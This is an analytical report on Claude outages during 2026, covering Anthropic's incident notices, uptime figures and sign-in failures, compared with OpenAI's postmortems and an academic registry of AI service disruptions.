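Anthropic's postmortem attributes the failure to slow storage after database maintenance and mentions no release. This is evidence against the most direct version of the theory that commenters put forward that day, that a faulty AI-written release of Claude.ai or Claude Code caused the outage.

AI may still have contributed less directly. Claude might have written the maintenance script, or AI-written features might have sent the database inefficient queries that left it with little spare capacity. Automatically generated queries were causing such problems before AI wrote much code. Zhang traces many resource-intensive queries at OpenAI to object-relational mappers, conventional tools that translate program code into database requests. One query that joined 12 tables caused several severe incidents.

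Some people who work on reliability have related worries. *Life comes at you fast*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity written on the day of another Claude incident, observes that AI may be transforming programmers' productivity but does not seem to have improved reliability as much. Palcuie suggested something similar in the talk, according to a summary on daily.dev: if AI makes software cheaper to produce, companies might build more complicated systems and have more incidents. Both ideas are plausible, but they concern the industry as a whole and are not evidence of what caused this outage.

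The commenters' inference is also weak. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, as they assumed, AI-written code was also running on the days when nothing broke. Clerk's two outages in early 2026 show that standard database features and a cloud provider's routine operations are enough to cause this kind of failure, and neither postmortem mentions AI-written code.

Palcuie describes Claude making a similar mistake. When Anthropic's model servers lose a cache of earlier calculations, they have to repeat the work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. When asked what happened, Claude repeatedly blamed the number of requests and recommended more servers, but the lost cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors. Palcuie had to correct it six or seven times.

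Anthropic has not published either of two kinds of evidence that would support the theory. One is a record showing that an AI agent wrote or ran the maintenance operation and that the agent's mistake slowed the storage. The other is a comparison across many incidents showing that AI-written changes failed more often than human-written changes of similar size and risk.

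## Other Claude outages in 2026

The database failure of 11 March was one of at least seven substantial Claude failures in March 2026. Anthropic named a cause for two of them.

| Date | Duration | Services affected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 3 h 58 min | Claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code, Claude for Government | None |
| 11 March | 2 h 54 min | Claude.ai; sign-ins to Claude Code and the Console | Slow database after maintenance |
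| 12 March | 3 h 40 min, in three parts | The model Claude Sonnet 4.6; Claude.ai in one part | None |
| 18 March | 49 min | Claude.ai; logging in and out of Claude Code | None |
| 19 March | 21 min | The model Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code | None |
| 25 March | At least 4 h 49 min, with breaks | Opus 4.6 on Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code; Console | None |
| 26–27 March | 9 h 46 min | Claude.ai, Console, API, Claude Code, Claude for Government | Degraded networking |

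Most of these durations run from Anthropic's first notice to its last, so they can include time after service had recovered. For 11 and 19 March, Anthropic reported when the errors began and ended. The times for 12 March come from *Incident History* (2026), a third-party copy of the status record. It also lists smaller faults, such as 48 minutes of failed API connections on 6 March and a desktop app that stopped responding for nearly two days from 8 March.

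Other counts differ because there is no agreed threshold for an outage. *Claude Has Had Eight Major Outages in March Alone* (2026), an article on a site about AI tools, counted eight by 25 March. It describes a Claude.ai failure from 13:45 to 15:43 UTC that day, overlapping with the errors on Opus 4.6. Complaints on Downdetector reportedly rose from 150 to over 5,300 within ten minutes, about three times the highest figure that journalists published on 11 March.

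### The failure of 2 March

Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC on a Monday. Most of the people who complained could not log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). At 12:21 Anthropic wrote that the API was "working as intended" and that the problems were with Claude.ai and with logging in and out. At 13:22 it said it had identified the issue and was implementing a fix. At 13:37 it reported that some API methods were not working. Anthropic had the fix ready at 15:25 and closed the incident at 15:47.

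An API method is a type of request that software can make. The most common asks a model for a reply, while others upload files or submit large batches of work. Anthropic did not name the methods that failed. If they rely on stored records, the 12:21 notice could have been accurate for ordinary requests to a model and wrong for the rest. The fault may also have spread after 12:21. Either way, Anthropic said it had identified the issue before it reported any trouble with the API, so its first diagnosis was probably incomplete.

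Anthropic opened a new incident later that day, at 16:50, for errors on Opus 4.6. Particle.news' *Claude Restored After Four Global Outages in 10 Hours*, a summary of press coverage, counts four incidents and puts full recovery at about 21:16 UTC. It also cites a peak of roughly 1,952 Downdetector reports in the United States and an assurance from Anthropic that the failures had not affected enterprise customers with internal integrations. That assurance seems to conflict with the notice about failing API methods, unless those customers used only the methods that kept working.

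### The failure of 26–27 March

The longest March outage in the table was almost the reverse of the 11 March outage. Requests to two models failed regardless of product, and none of Anthropic's updates mentioned sign-ins.

Pingoru, a company that checks status pages every five minutes and sells alerts, recorded the full sequence in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic posted its first notice at 06:59 UTC on 27 March, which was 23:59 on 26 March in California and explains the two dates. It posted nothing more until 11:21, when it added that Sonnet 4.6 was failing too. Sonnet 4.6 had recovered by 12:00. At 13:34 Anthropic wrote that the error rate on Opus 4.6 was hovering around 0.4%, "which is still high". Errors returned to their baseline at 13:40, but Anthropic did not consider the problem fully mitigated until 16:30.

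The 0.4% figure is unusually informative because Anthropic rarely publishes error rates. It means one request in 250 was failing and Anthropic's normal rate is lower. An individual user would hardly have noticed by then. The outage lasted about 6 hours 40 minutes if measured to the return to baseline, three hours less than the duration in the table.

In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed the errors to degraded network performance that disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves the models. Engineers ended the outage by moving the affected work to healthy machines. A member of Anthropic's reliability team posted the same explanation in the Hacker News thread *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (timpera, 2026), but wrote "our cloud infrastructure" where the copy of the status notice has "our infrastructure". The word "cloud" may mean the machines were rented, but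 Anthropic did not name a provider or explain why the network had slowed.

### Whether rising demand caused the March failures

Anthropic and several journalists linked the March failures to a rush of new users. Demand had certainly grown, but it is harder to establish whether it triggered any particular outage.

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's 20 April announcement of a computing agreement with Amazon. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Anthropic (2026). Revenue is only a rough guide to load, since a large customer may pay for capacity it uses at night, and free users pay nothing. Particle.news cites company data from early March showing that free users had risen by over 60% since January and paid subscriptions had doubled since October. Gaugr's *How Anthropic Uses Claude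 to Fix Claude* (2026), a software vendor's article about a talk by Anthropic's reliability team, reports more than a million new signups a day. That averages about 12 a second, which is not many for a large database. Continued use of those accounts is probably a heavier burden than the signups.

None of these figures isolates the effect of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was under way by 2 March and concerned the military's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. The company's percentages start in October or January, and its revenue comparison starts in December. The idea that the dispute brought in new users fits the rise in app downloads that Particle.news mentions, a simultaneous jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, and the outside traffic estimate that Hacker News commenters cited on 11 March. But Anthropic has not published daily user numbers from before and after the dispute became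 public.

On 2 March, Anthropic reportedly cited unprecedented demand while it was still investigating the causes. In April it wrote more definitely that consumer growth had "impacted reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max, and Team users", especially at peak hours. This admission concerns the service in general and does not assign a cause to any one outage. It also leaves out Enterprise customers and businesses on the API, whose requests failed on 27 March along with everyone else's.

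The start times of some failures support the demand explanation. The failures of 12, 18, 19 and 25 March all began between 13:45 and 15:53 UTC, which is mid to late morning in New York and afternoon in Europe. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) gives the start time for 19 March. Anthropic's notices of 25 March (2026), which have the same title, record a fix at 15:37, renewed errors by 16:58 and another recurrence at 19:53. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if engineers kept restoring a service that was short of capacity. However, companies also release software and change settings during working hours, and a faulty release could produce the same timing.

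A daily peak in American use cannot have triggered the failures of 2 and 27 March. The first began before 7 a.m. in New York, and the second began at midnight in California, before most European offices had opened. Load at those hours may still have been higher than Anthropic's systems could comfortably handle.

Both causes that Anthropic named, database maintenance and a degraded network, reduce a system's capacity rather than increase demand on it. High demand can make such a fault worse, as it may have done on 11 March. Anthropic has been willing to blame demand publicly. On 17 November, it wrote that Claude Meetings, a test feature that lets Claude join calls, had seen "higher than expected demand" the previous day. It did not mention high demand in its notices for the March outages.

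Demand is therefore a good explanation of why Claude was fragile that spring, and a plausible cause of the unexplained errors at busy hours. But the evidence does not show that demand started any of the seven failures. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of requests and the available capacity in the minutes before each failure.

### Uptime in spring and afterwards

Claude's official uptime fell during the spring and had recovered by late August. Each figure below covers the 90 days before the date given. The last column converts Claude.ai's shortfall from 100% uptime into hours of complete outage. Partial outages count for 30% of their length, so users had trouble for longer than the hours shown.

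| 90 days to | Claude.ai | API | Claude.ai shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 99.23% | 99.28% | 16.6 h |
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 25.5 h |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 13.8 h |

The March figures appear in the article that counted eight outages, which took them from the status page. The other figures come directly from Anthropic. The period to 10 June begins around 12 March, so the lowest figures leave out the database outage but include the networking failure and a long run of errors on particular models. Anthropic opened five incidents on 1 June. On 5 June, several models failed at about the same time and recovered one by one over two hours.

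Claude for Government had 99.92% uptime in the same period, and 100% in the 90 days to 26 August. It presumably has far fewer users than Claude.ai, and perhaps its own servers. Its better record could mean that the main service was overloaded, or that separate servers protected Claude for Government from failures elsewhere.

The 26 August percentages are the latest official ones. For the months since, the best evidence is the number of incidents Anthropic has posted. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) records 36 for Claude.ai in April, 36 in May, 43 in June, 44 in July, 22 in August and 9 in September. The count later rose again. Pingoru's *Is Claude.ai down?* (2026) counted 38 in the 90 days to 20 November, and subtracting the incidents from before 25 October leaves about 16 for the four weeks from that date.

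Incident counts give a four-minute overload the same weight as a three-hour outage, and they rise when a company adds products or reports small faults more diligently. Most incidents are fairly short. *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (outages.live, 2026) gives a median duration of 42 minutes for the 47 Anthropic incidents in the 90 days to 13 November.

Pingoru also shows an uptime of 91.80% for Claude.ai in the 90 days to 20 November, which would mean 177 hours of downtime. It appears to count every hour in which any incident was open. About 115 of those hours came from two long incidents, the fault in Claude Meetings and a problem with Apple account sign-in that mainly affected new users. Most people could use the chatbot normally throughout both, so 91.80% is not comparable with Anthropic's percentages. Pingoru's hourly figures for June have a similar flaw.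 They show an open incident for half the month, probably because Anthropic posted a notice on 13 June that it had suspended access to two models, and left the notice open for 19 days.

### Sign-in failures after March

On 15 April the API and the sign-in system failed together, but the API recovered first. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) first reports errors on all three products at 14:53 UTC. At 15:20 Anthropic wrote that the API had fully recovered and that people already logged in to Claude Code could still use it, but that logging in was "still broken". At 15:40 it described Claude.ai and the Console as down. Sign-ins stabilised at about 16:29, and Anthropic closed the incident at 17:42.

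The 15:20 notice gives the time of the API's recovery as "8:01 PT / 16:01 UTC", but 8:01 in California was 15:01 UTC, and 16:01 UTC had not yet happened. The API therefore recovered eight minutes after the first notice, almost an hour and a half before sign-ins did. (Anthropic made a similar mistake on 29 July, when it gave the end of an outage as 1:26 p.m. in California and 21:26 UTC, which are an hour apart.) Anthropic's page gives 15:40 as the time of the notice describing Claude.ai as down, but Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) gives 15:57. Either Anthropic changed the time afterwards or Pingoru recorded the notice late.

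Anthropic confirmed that during this incident, users who were already logged in could keep using Claude Code even though new logins failed. This is the best available evidence for the explanation of why some programmers could work through the 11 March outage while others could not.

Shorter sign-in failures followed in the summer. On 16 July, employees of companies that use single sign-on, where the employer's own system confirms their identity, could not sign in for about an hour. On 4 August, some users could not log in to Claude.ai or Claude Code, and some requests to models also failed. Anthropic reported recovery 16 minutes after its first notice. On 16 August, it opened an incident about sign-ins and extended it to the API and the Console within four minutes. On 24 August, sign-ins failed twice, for six minutes and then for eight, according to Anthropic. It announced the first failure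 more than an hour after it had ended.

The 29 September outage was broader. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's eight updates. Errors began at 14:00 UTC across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), and some API requests failed. In its first notice, at 14:21, Anthropic warned that users might have to sign in again. Engineers brought the first set of errors under control at 14:36, but a second fault kept many people from signing in, starting new chats, buying anything or uploading files. At 15:00 Anthropic asked users who were signed in not to sign out.

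The advice not to sign out made sense while sign-in was broken and existing conversations were mostly working again. But it was already out of date when Anthropic posted it at 15:00, because Anthropic later put the recovery at 14:59. At 15:08, *Is Claude down for you?* (Schenck, 2026), on the news site Android Authority, repeated the advice and reported that sign-in was still failing. Anthropic announced the recovery at 15:11.

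Anthropic also admitted that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved. It had made no such statement after the 11 March outage, when users saw conversations disappear.

On 13 November, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) opened at 09:58 UTC with a problem authenticating users. It did not list the API among the affected services. Anthropic closed that incident at 11:58 and opened a second at 13:09, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026). By 14:03 the problems had spread to the connectors that link Claude to other software, security scans, and hosted agents. At 15:33 Anthropic reported that errors on the main products were back to normal, but some scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and others had not run at all. Anthropic did not explain either incident, so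 the second could have been the first fault returning in a worse form, a side effect of the first repair, or unrelated.

Anthropic's notices name no cause for any of the sign-in outages in this group, so it is unclear whether the database problem of 11 March was behind any of them. A sign-in has many steps, and a fault in any one of them looks much the same to the user. Apple sign-in failed again on 17 November, for nearly four hours, while people with Google or email logins got in normally. A slow account database would probably have blocked all three kinds of login.

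The services that fail together are a better clue to where a fault lies than the error message. On 11 March the chatbot and sign-ins failed while API keys worked, and the same happened on 18 March, on 24 August and in the first incident of 13 November. These outages are the most likely to have come from a fault in the same part of the system, though that part could be a sign-in server or a network link rather than the database. On 4 August, 16 August and 29 September, Anthropic also reported trouble with model requests or the API, which suggests a fault in a part that more services share, or two faults at once.

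### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's largest response was to buy computing capacity. Under the April agreement, it committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, according to GeekWire. The deal gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic expected a meaningful amount within three months and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year.

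A week before the announcement, OpenAI had called Anthropic's failure to acquire enough computing power a "strategic misstep". As a competitor, OpenAI has a strong incentive to argue this, but Anthropic conceded part of the point in its own statement about strain at peak hours.

The timing is consistent with the new capacity having helped. The three months from the announcement ended on 20 July, and the number of incidents on Claude.ai halved in August, then fell by more than half in September. But Anthropic has not credited the improvement to the Amazon chips, and other suppliers' hardware, better software or a quiet August could also explain it. The number rose again in the autumn.

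More chips would do little to prevent sign-in failures, because the chips run models and do not store accounts. Eight of the sign-in failures described above happened after 20 July.

Anthropic has also rationed a service that was short of capacity. When Claude failed to join many calls on 16 November, the company paused the feature that adds it to meetings automatically. It restored service to Enterprise customers first. Team customers, who are on a cheaper plan, could not add Claude to new calls by hand until the following day. Service was back to normal by 19 November, though some Team customers still could not use the automatic option.

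Anthropic's AI Reliability Engineering group uses Claude to investigate failures. Its members have spoken publicly about their methods, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a plan for preventing outages or any account of separating sign-in from its other systems. Runtime's newsletter article *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* said the services were still failing "at an alarming rate" months after Anthropic had acknowledged the problem.

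On 13 November, eight months after the database outage, the chatbot, the Console and Claude Code again lost sign-ins at the same time, so they evidently still depended on something in common. The API was not listed as affected that morning, as on 11 March, so software with API keys was still protected from that kind of fault.

Anthropic's notices became more useful over the year, though not consistently. During the March database outage, the company once went 95 minutes without an update. On 29 September, it posted updates no more than 19 minutes apart until service had recovered, told users what still worked and said when to expect the next notice. But on 13 November, it posted nothing for 67 minutes after announcing the sign-in failure. On 14 August, a faulty security certificate kept people from reaching the status page for about three hours.

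Outages continued into December, although the most recent model failures were short or quickly repaired. On 23 November, requests to nearly all current Claude models returned errors. Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, but IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that it took 1 hour 18 minutes for everything to look normal. Four days later, errors on Claude Fable 5.2 lasted 16 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026* (2026).

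On 2 December the models were working, but a billing problem delayed credits that customers had bought, and some could not use Claude until the credits arrived. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) gives the duration as 1 hour 14 minutes. A similar delay on 1 October caused some API requests to fail for lack of credit, and Anthropic took about two hours to fix it.

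## Two OpenAI outages set off by routine changes

OpenAI has published far more than Anthropic about why its services fail. Two of its postmortems describe outages that, like the Claude outage of 11 March, began with routine work on supporting systems. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring tool disrupted every OpenAI product for up to 4 hours 22 minutes. On 10 June 2025, an automatic update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models, and full recovery took more than 15 hours.

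### 11 December 2024: a monitoring tool overloads the clusters

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers that a program called Kubernetes manages. Each cluster has a data plane, the machines that do work such as running models, and a control plane, which administers those machines and carries out changes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers deployed a telemetry service to collect better measurements of the control planes, as part of a push to improve reliability.

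The new service's settings made every machine in a cluster send expensive requests to the control plane, and each request cost more in a larger cluster. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of machines, the total load rose with its square:

total load ∝ number of machines × cost per machine ∝ n × n = n²

A cluster of 2,000 machines would then put 400 times as much load on its control plane as a test cluster of 100. (These sizes are invented, as OpenAI mentions only "thousands of nodes".) That would explain why the service had worked in a test (staging) cluster the day before. Only clusters above a certain size had problems.

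Before the rollout, engineers had also measured processor and memory use in all the clusters, because they mainly worried that the tool would take resources from other programs. They did not measure the load on the control plane. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) credits them for the checks they did make, and argues that the failure came from an unexpected interaction between systems rather than from any one component.

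The next step in the failure supports that reading. The data plane can largely run without the control plane, so the overload alone need not have cut anyone off. But OpenAI's services used DNS, a directory of network addresses, to find one another, and DNS in these clusters depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent DNS answers, so everything seemed to work at first. As the copies expired over the next 20 minutes, services could no longer find one another and users' requests failed. Lookups for fresh addresses then added still more load.

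| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:23 | Engineers merge the change, which starts the rollout |
| 14:51 | The change begins to reach clusters |
| 15:13 | Alerts notify engineers |
| 15:16 | Customers begin to see errors; engineers identify the cause |
| 15:20 | The rollout finishes |
| 15:27 | Engineers start moving traffic to healthier clusters |
| 15:40 | The disruption reaches its worst point |
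| 16:36 | The first cluster recovers |
| 19:38 | The last cluster recovers |

The rollout continued for seven minutes after the first alert and four minutes after the diagnosis. OpenAI does not say whether anyone tried to stop it. The outage was worst 20 minutes after the rollout ended, which fits the explanation about expiring addresses.

Engineers knew at 15:16 that they had to remove the telemetry service, but removing it required the control plane, which was so overloaded that they couldn't access it. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control plane's administrative interface, and adding servers to the control plane, all in parallel. (If load did grow with the square of cluster size, halving a cluster would have cut the load to a quarter.) The first cluster still took 80 minutes to recover. Others stayed impaired for longer because many services restarted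 together and exceeded download limits.

ChatGPT had mostly recovered by 17:45, and both it and the video generator Sora had fully recovered by 19:01. The API was largely back at 17:36, but some models took until 19:38.

OpenAI promised to roll out all infrastructure configuration changes in stages, monitoring both the clusters and the services on them. It also promised to test its defences by deliberately introducing faults, create emergency "break-glass" access to the control plane, make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, and speed up cluster restarts.

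### 10 June 2025: an update disconnects the model servers

The second outage began at 23:36 Pacific time on 9 June, or 06:36 UTC on 10 June. It affected cloud-hosted servers with GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run the models. A daily operating-system update restarted the program that manages each server's network connection. That program conflicted with a networking agent OpenAI had installed, causing the server to lose its routes, the instructions for where to send network traffic. The affected servers could no longer communicate, according to OpenAI.

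ChatGPT and the API therefore had fewer servers to share. At 01:45 Pacific time, errors were still around 5% while OpenAI redistributed the remaining capacity. They later peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, with the heaviest disruption between 02:00 and 08:00. OpenAI does not explain the increase. Demand was probably rising as the European workday continued and people on the American east coast woke up, and the daily update may have reached more machines.

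Alerts went off at once, but engineers did not start re-imaging the servers (reinstalling their system software from a clean copy) until 02:00, almost two and a half hours after the first failures. An automated process began restarting the remaining machines at 06:49. Most capacity was back by 08:00, the API had fully recovered by 12:30, and OpenAI declared everything restored at 15:00.

OpenAI attributes part of the delay to a lack of break-glass tools for reconnecting the servers quickly. As in December 2024, the fault had disabled the usual way of repairing it. OpenAI had promised emergency access six months earlier, but to the Kubernetes control plane, not to individual servers without a network. Its promise of staged rollouts is harder to reconcile with the outage, because it covered "all infrastructure-related configuration changes", yet a daily update could still disconnect a significant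 number of servers without anyone at OpenAI choosing to deploy it. OpenAI may not have regarded an automatic update as a configuration change.

By the time OpenAI published the postmortem, it had turned off automatic daily updates on its GPU machines and removed the conflict between the two networking programs. It was also auditing other machines for similar risks, working on faster recovery, and planning regular disaster drills.

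### Whether the fixes held in 2026

OpenAI published causes for at least eight outages between February and August 2026. For outages with two separate periods, the durations in the table exclude the gap between the periods.

| Date | Duration | What began it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 2 h 53 min | A configuration change |
| 4 March | 30 min | A backlog of automated infrastructure changes |
| 20 April | 1 h 42 min | A temporary fault in a supporting system |
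| 14 July | 40 min | A change to web traffic routing |
| 21 July | 32 min | A provider's unintended database maintenance |
| 23 July | 6 h 42 min | A provider's network maintenance |
| 25 July | 1 h 25 min | A configuration update |
| 19 August | 29 min | A deployment of a sign-in service |

The February outage was an early test of the promise to stage rollouts, and the result was poor. According to OpenAI (2026), the change had passed internal testing and caused no trouble in staging, as in December 2024, but in production it broke logins and ChatGPT conversations in several regions before engineers switched it off. A staged rollout is meant to catch such a fault while few users are exposed to it.

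Two of the July outages showed the same weakness in how OpenAI rolled out changes. On 14 July, a routing change sent too much web traffic to a small part of OpenAI's capacity, and existing safeguards did not stop it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. The company promised to limit how much traffic a staged rollout could move at once. On 25 July, a configuration update broke sign-ins and other functions, and OpenAI (2026) promised to monitor changes for longer before they reached all users. Both measures are part of the kind of gradual, monitored rollout that OpenAI had committed to 19 months earlier.

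That sample is biased, because a staged rollout that catches a bad change produces no outage and no postmortem. OpenAI has also reversed bad changes sooner. Recovery took 40 minutes on 14 July and 51 minutes for most regions on 3 February, and neither postmortem mentions engineers being locked out. The emergency access OpenAI promised in 2024 may explain this, but none of these changes is known to have overloaded a Kubernetes control plane, so it is unclear whether they tested that access.

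On 25 July engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking the bad one. An automated deployment restored the bad configuration 94 minutes later and caused a second disruption. OpenAI promised to check that configurations and services were compatible. Twenty-five days later, according to OpenAI (2026), a deployment left two incompatible configurations in its authentication systems, and sign-ins failed again. Perhaps the new checks were unfinished or did not cover that combination.

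The clearest repeated problem was retries. In February, repeated login attempts added load and slowed recovery in one region, so OpenAI said it was introducing circuit breakers, which temporarily stop requests to a failing service. On 20 April, 76 days later, retries again worsened an overload, this time in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. OpenAI (2026) again listed circuit breakers and better retry behaviour among its planned improvements. It had not said that the February work was complete, so the fix may have been slow to arrive rather than ineffective.

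Protective systems can also cause trouble. Before the outage of 4 March, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automated systems kept queueing adjustments based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the queued changes ran all at once and took many model servers out of service, according to OpenAI (2026). The telemetry service of December 2024 was also part of an effort to improve reliability.

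On 23 July, a provider's maintenance system removed network routes from part of the provider's own network. Routes had also disappeared in June 2025, but this time OpenAI's ban on automatic updates to its GPU machines could not have helped, because the change was made on the provider's side. Engineers began shifting traffic to other regions after 65 minutes. The provider had restored the routes by about 11:26 Pacific time, but its automatic defences against traffic floods then blocked traffic in more regions, and full recovery took another three hours. Recovery depended on OpenAI's general readiness, which it had promised in 2025 to improve with drills, yet a failure in one region's network still disrupted several products for hours. OpenAI (2026) responded with plans for broader failover and more recovery exercises.

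### The closest match to 11 March

On 21 July 2026, database maintenance again blocked sign-ins while requests to models continued. An infrastructure provider had carried out maintenance that OpenAI did not intend, which reduced the backup capacity of a database behind OpenAI's identity services. The provider then restarted the database twice, the second time automatically. Some users could not sign in to ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API Platform, OpenAI's website for developers. People already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and API completions (requests that ask a model for text) were not directly affected, according to OpenAI (2026).

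OpenAI had known for years that database maintenance could cause outages. In February 2023, a cloud provider's routine maintenance left OpenAI's read replicas unable to return to service. The main database had switched to a standby as planned, but the replicas had no equivalent protection. According to OpenAI's *Outage on all models* (2023), engineers prioritized text completions and authentication, and restored completion requests in under three hours. Other services took over 14 hours to recover fully. New replicas bypassed the program that limits database connections, which caused another short outage. A holiday weekend and a change of on-call staff slowed the work.

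Nine months later, maintenance took down both read replicas of a database that OpenAI used for authentication across its systems. According to OpenAI's postmortem, up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed and the disruption lasted more than three and a half hours. The postmortem gives no year, but Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) dates the event to 21 November 2023. OpenAI paused similar maintenance and promised to review future maintenance in advance and keep spare capacity ready.

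Those promises did not prevent the July 2026 outage, but the provider had started that maintenance by accident, so an advance review would probably not have caught it. The outage did much less damage, with two interruptions of 22 and 10 minutes that mostly affected new sign-ins. This may be partly because the faults were different. OpenAI has since made the sign-in system less dependent on the database, to try to let people log in even when the database fails. The outages of 25 July and 19 August had other causes and did not test that change.

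### What the postmortems disclose

The two long OpenAI outages and the Claude outage all began in supporting systems rather than in a model, and what users lost depended on which system failed. Almost everything at OpenAI relied on the cluster directory that broke in December 2024, and both ChatGPT and the API needed the GPU servers that lost their network connections in June 2025. Anthropic's database served the chatbot and sign-ins, so software with API keys could keep working. The postmortems give enough detail for this comparison but differ greatly in what else they include.

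| Question | OpenAI, December 2024 | OpenAI, June 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the change? | A new telemetry service | An update that restarted a network program | Unspecified database maintenance |
| How did the company test it? | In staging, plus checks of processor and memory use | Not stated | Not stated |
| When did engineers find the cause? | As customers began to see errors | Not stated | Not stated |
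| What share of requests failed? | Not stated | Up to 35% on ChatGPT, 25% on the API | Not stated |
| Why was recovery slow? | Overload locked engineers out | No tool could quickly reconnect the servers | Not stated |
| What would prevent a repeat? | Five planned measures | Two completed fixes and three continuing efforts | Not stated |

Knowing how a company tested a change helps distinguish a careless rollout from a test that missed something, and the two call for different remedies. OpenAI's engineers tested the telemetry service, but on a cluster too small to reveal the problem. Anthropic might have rehearsed its maintenance on a smaller or less busy copy of the database and missed a problem in the same way, or it might not have rehearsed at all.

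The reason for a slow recovery matters as much. OpenAI diagnosed the December fault within minutes, then spent hours trying to regain access. Anthropic's engineers may have spent most of their 2 hours 54 minutes looking for the cause, waiting for a maintenance job they could not safely interrupt, or switching to another server. Better monitoring would help them find the cause sooner but would do little about the other two delays.

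Anthropic published much faster than OpenAI, telling its customers the same afternoon that the database was at fault. OpenAI's account of its December 2024 outage was public within two days, since *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) linked to it on 13 December. A company can publish a short statement on the day and a fuller one later.

A fuller account need not be long or reveal much about a company's systems. OpenAI's postmortem for 21 July 2026 runs to a few hundred words and doesn't name the provider or the database software, but it explains who started the maintenance, why sign-ins failed twice, who could keep working and what OpenAI was changing. Details about error messages can also be useful. After an outage on 2 June, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Codex requests had wrongly received error 429 (too many requests). A similar sentence from Anthropic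 could have explained the 401 errors that Claude users reported on 11 March.

OpenAI's greater openness has not prevented further outages, and outsiders cannot verify the improvements it says it has made. Customers can, however, check its lists of improvements against the next failure. Its February and April 2026 postmortems, for example, show that retries made both outages worse. Claude's sign-ins failed again a week after 11 March. Anthropic published neither a cause for that failure nor a list of fixes for the first one, so its customers could not tell whether the same fault had returned.

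## How often AI services fail, and why

Researchers have studied AI outages using public status pages, which cover many companies but seldom give a cause. They have also used Microsoft's internal incident files, which describe causes in detail but cover only that company.

### A registry of public reports

The broadest public collection is the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA). Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge built it to study how outages affect people who write trading software for blockchains. Wu (2026) gathered 8,189 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They came from official status pages, companies' postmortems, archived web pages, alert sites such as StatusGator and IsDown, news stories and developer forums.

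The same failure often appears in several reports. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, opened 35 consecutive hourly tickets for one outage of its Kimi models in July 2026. Wu merged reports that matched in time and affected component, which left 5,868 incidents at 30 providers. Where sources disagreed, Wu gave priority to official pages, then archived copies, then alert sites and users' reports. Each incident begins at the earliest recorded start time, even if the company gave that time only afterwards.

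Nearly half of those incidents (2,783) came from cloud hosts, coding tools and general internet infrastructure, most of which Wu included for comparison. The other 3,085 came from the 17 companies that make AI models. From these, Wu selected 709 disruptions that affected developers' services, such as APIs and coding agents, and lasted from one to 24 hours. The table leaves out MiniMax, which had only five of these disruptions, and shows the five other companies with the most AI incidents, plus Google. The last column is total hours divided by the number of disruptions.

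| Company | All incidents | Developer disruptions, 1–24 h | Total hours | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 h |
| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 h |
| Moonshot | 579 | 60 | 180.2 | 3.0 h |
| Mistral | 201 | 15 | 30.9 | 2.1 h |
| xAI | 196 | 61 | 234.4 | 3.8 h |
| Google | 97 | 37 | 217.7 | 5.9 h |
| All 17 companies | 3,085 | 709 | 2,586.5 | 3.6 h |

The registry covers 666 days, so Anthropic had one such disruption about every 2.2 days and OpenAI about every 3.8 days. Anthropic's 838 hours are roughly 5% of the period. Official uptime can still be around 99%, because an incident can affect only one model or a small share of requests.

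### How unusual 11 March was

The database outage lasted 2 hours 54 minutes by Anthropic's account, eight minutes longer than the company's mean in AIDA and more than two hours shorter than OpenAI's mean. Under Wu's rules, it should appear as one incident starting at 14:17 UTC. It could be counted among the 303 developer disruptions or left out, depending on how they are classified, because it did not affect the API and affected Claude Code only through sign-ins.

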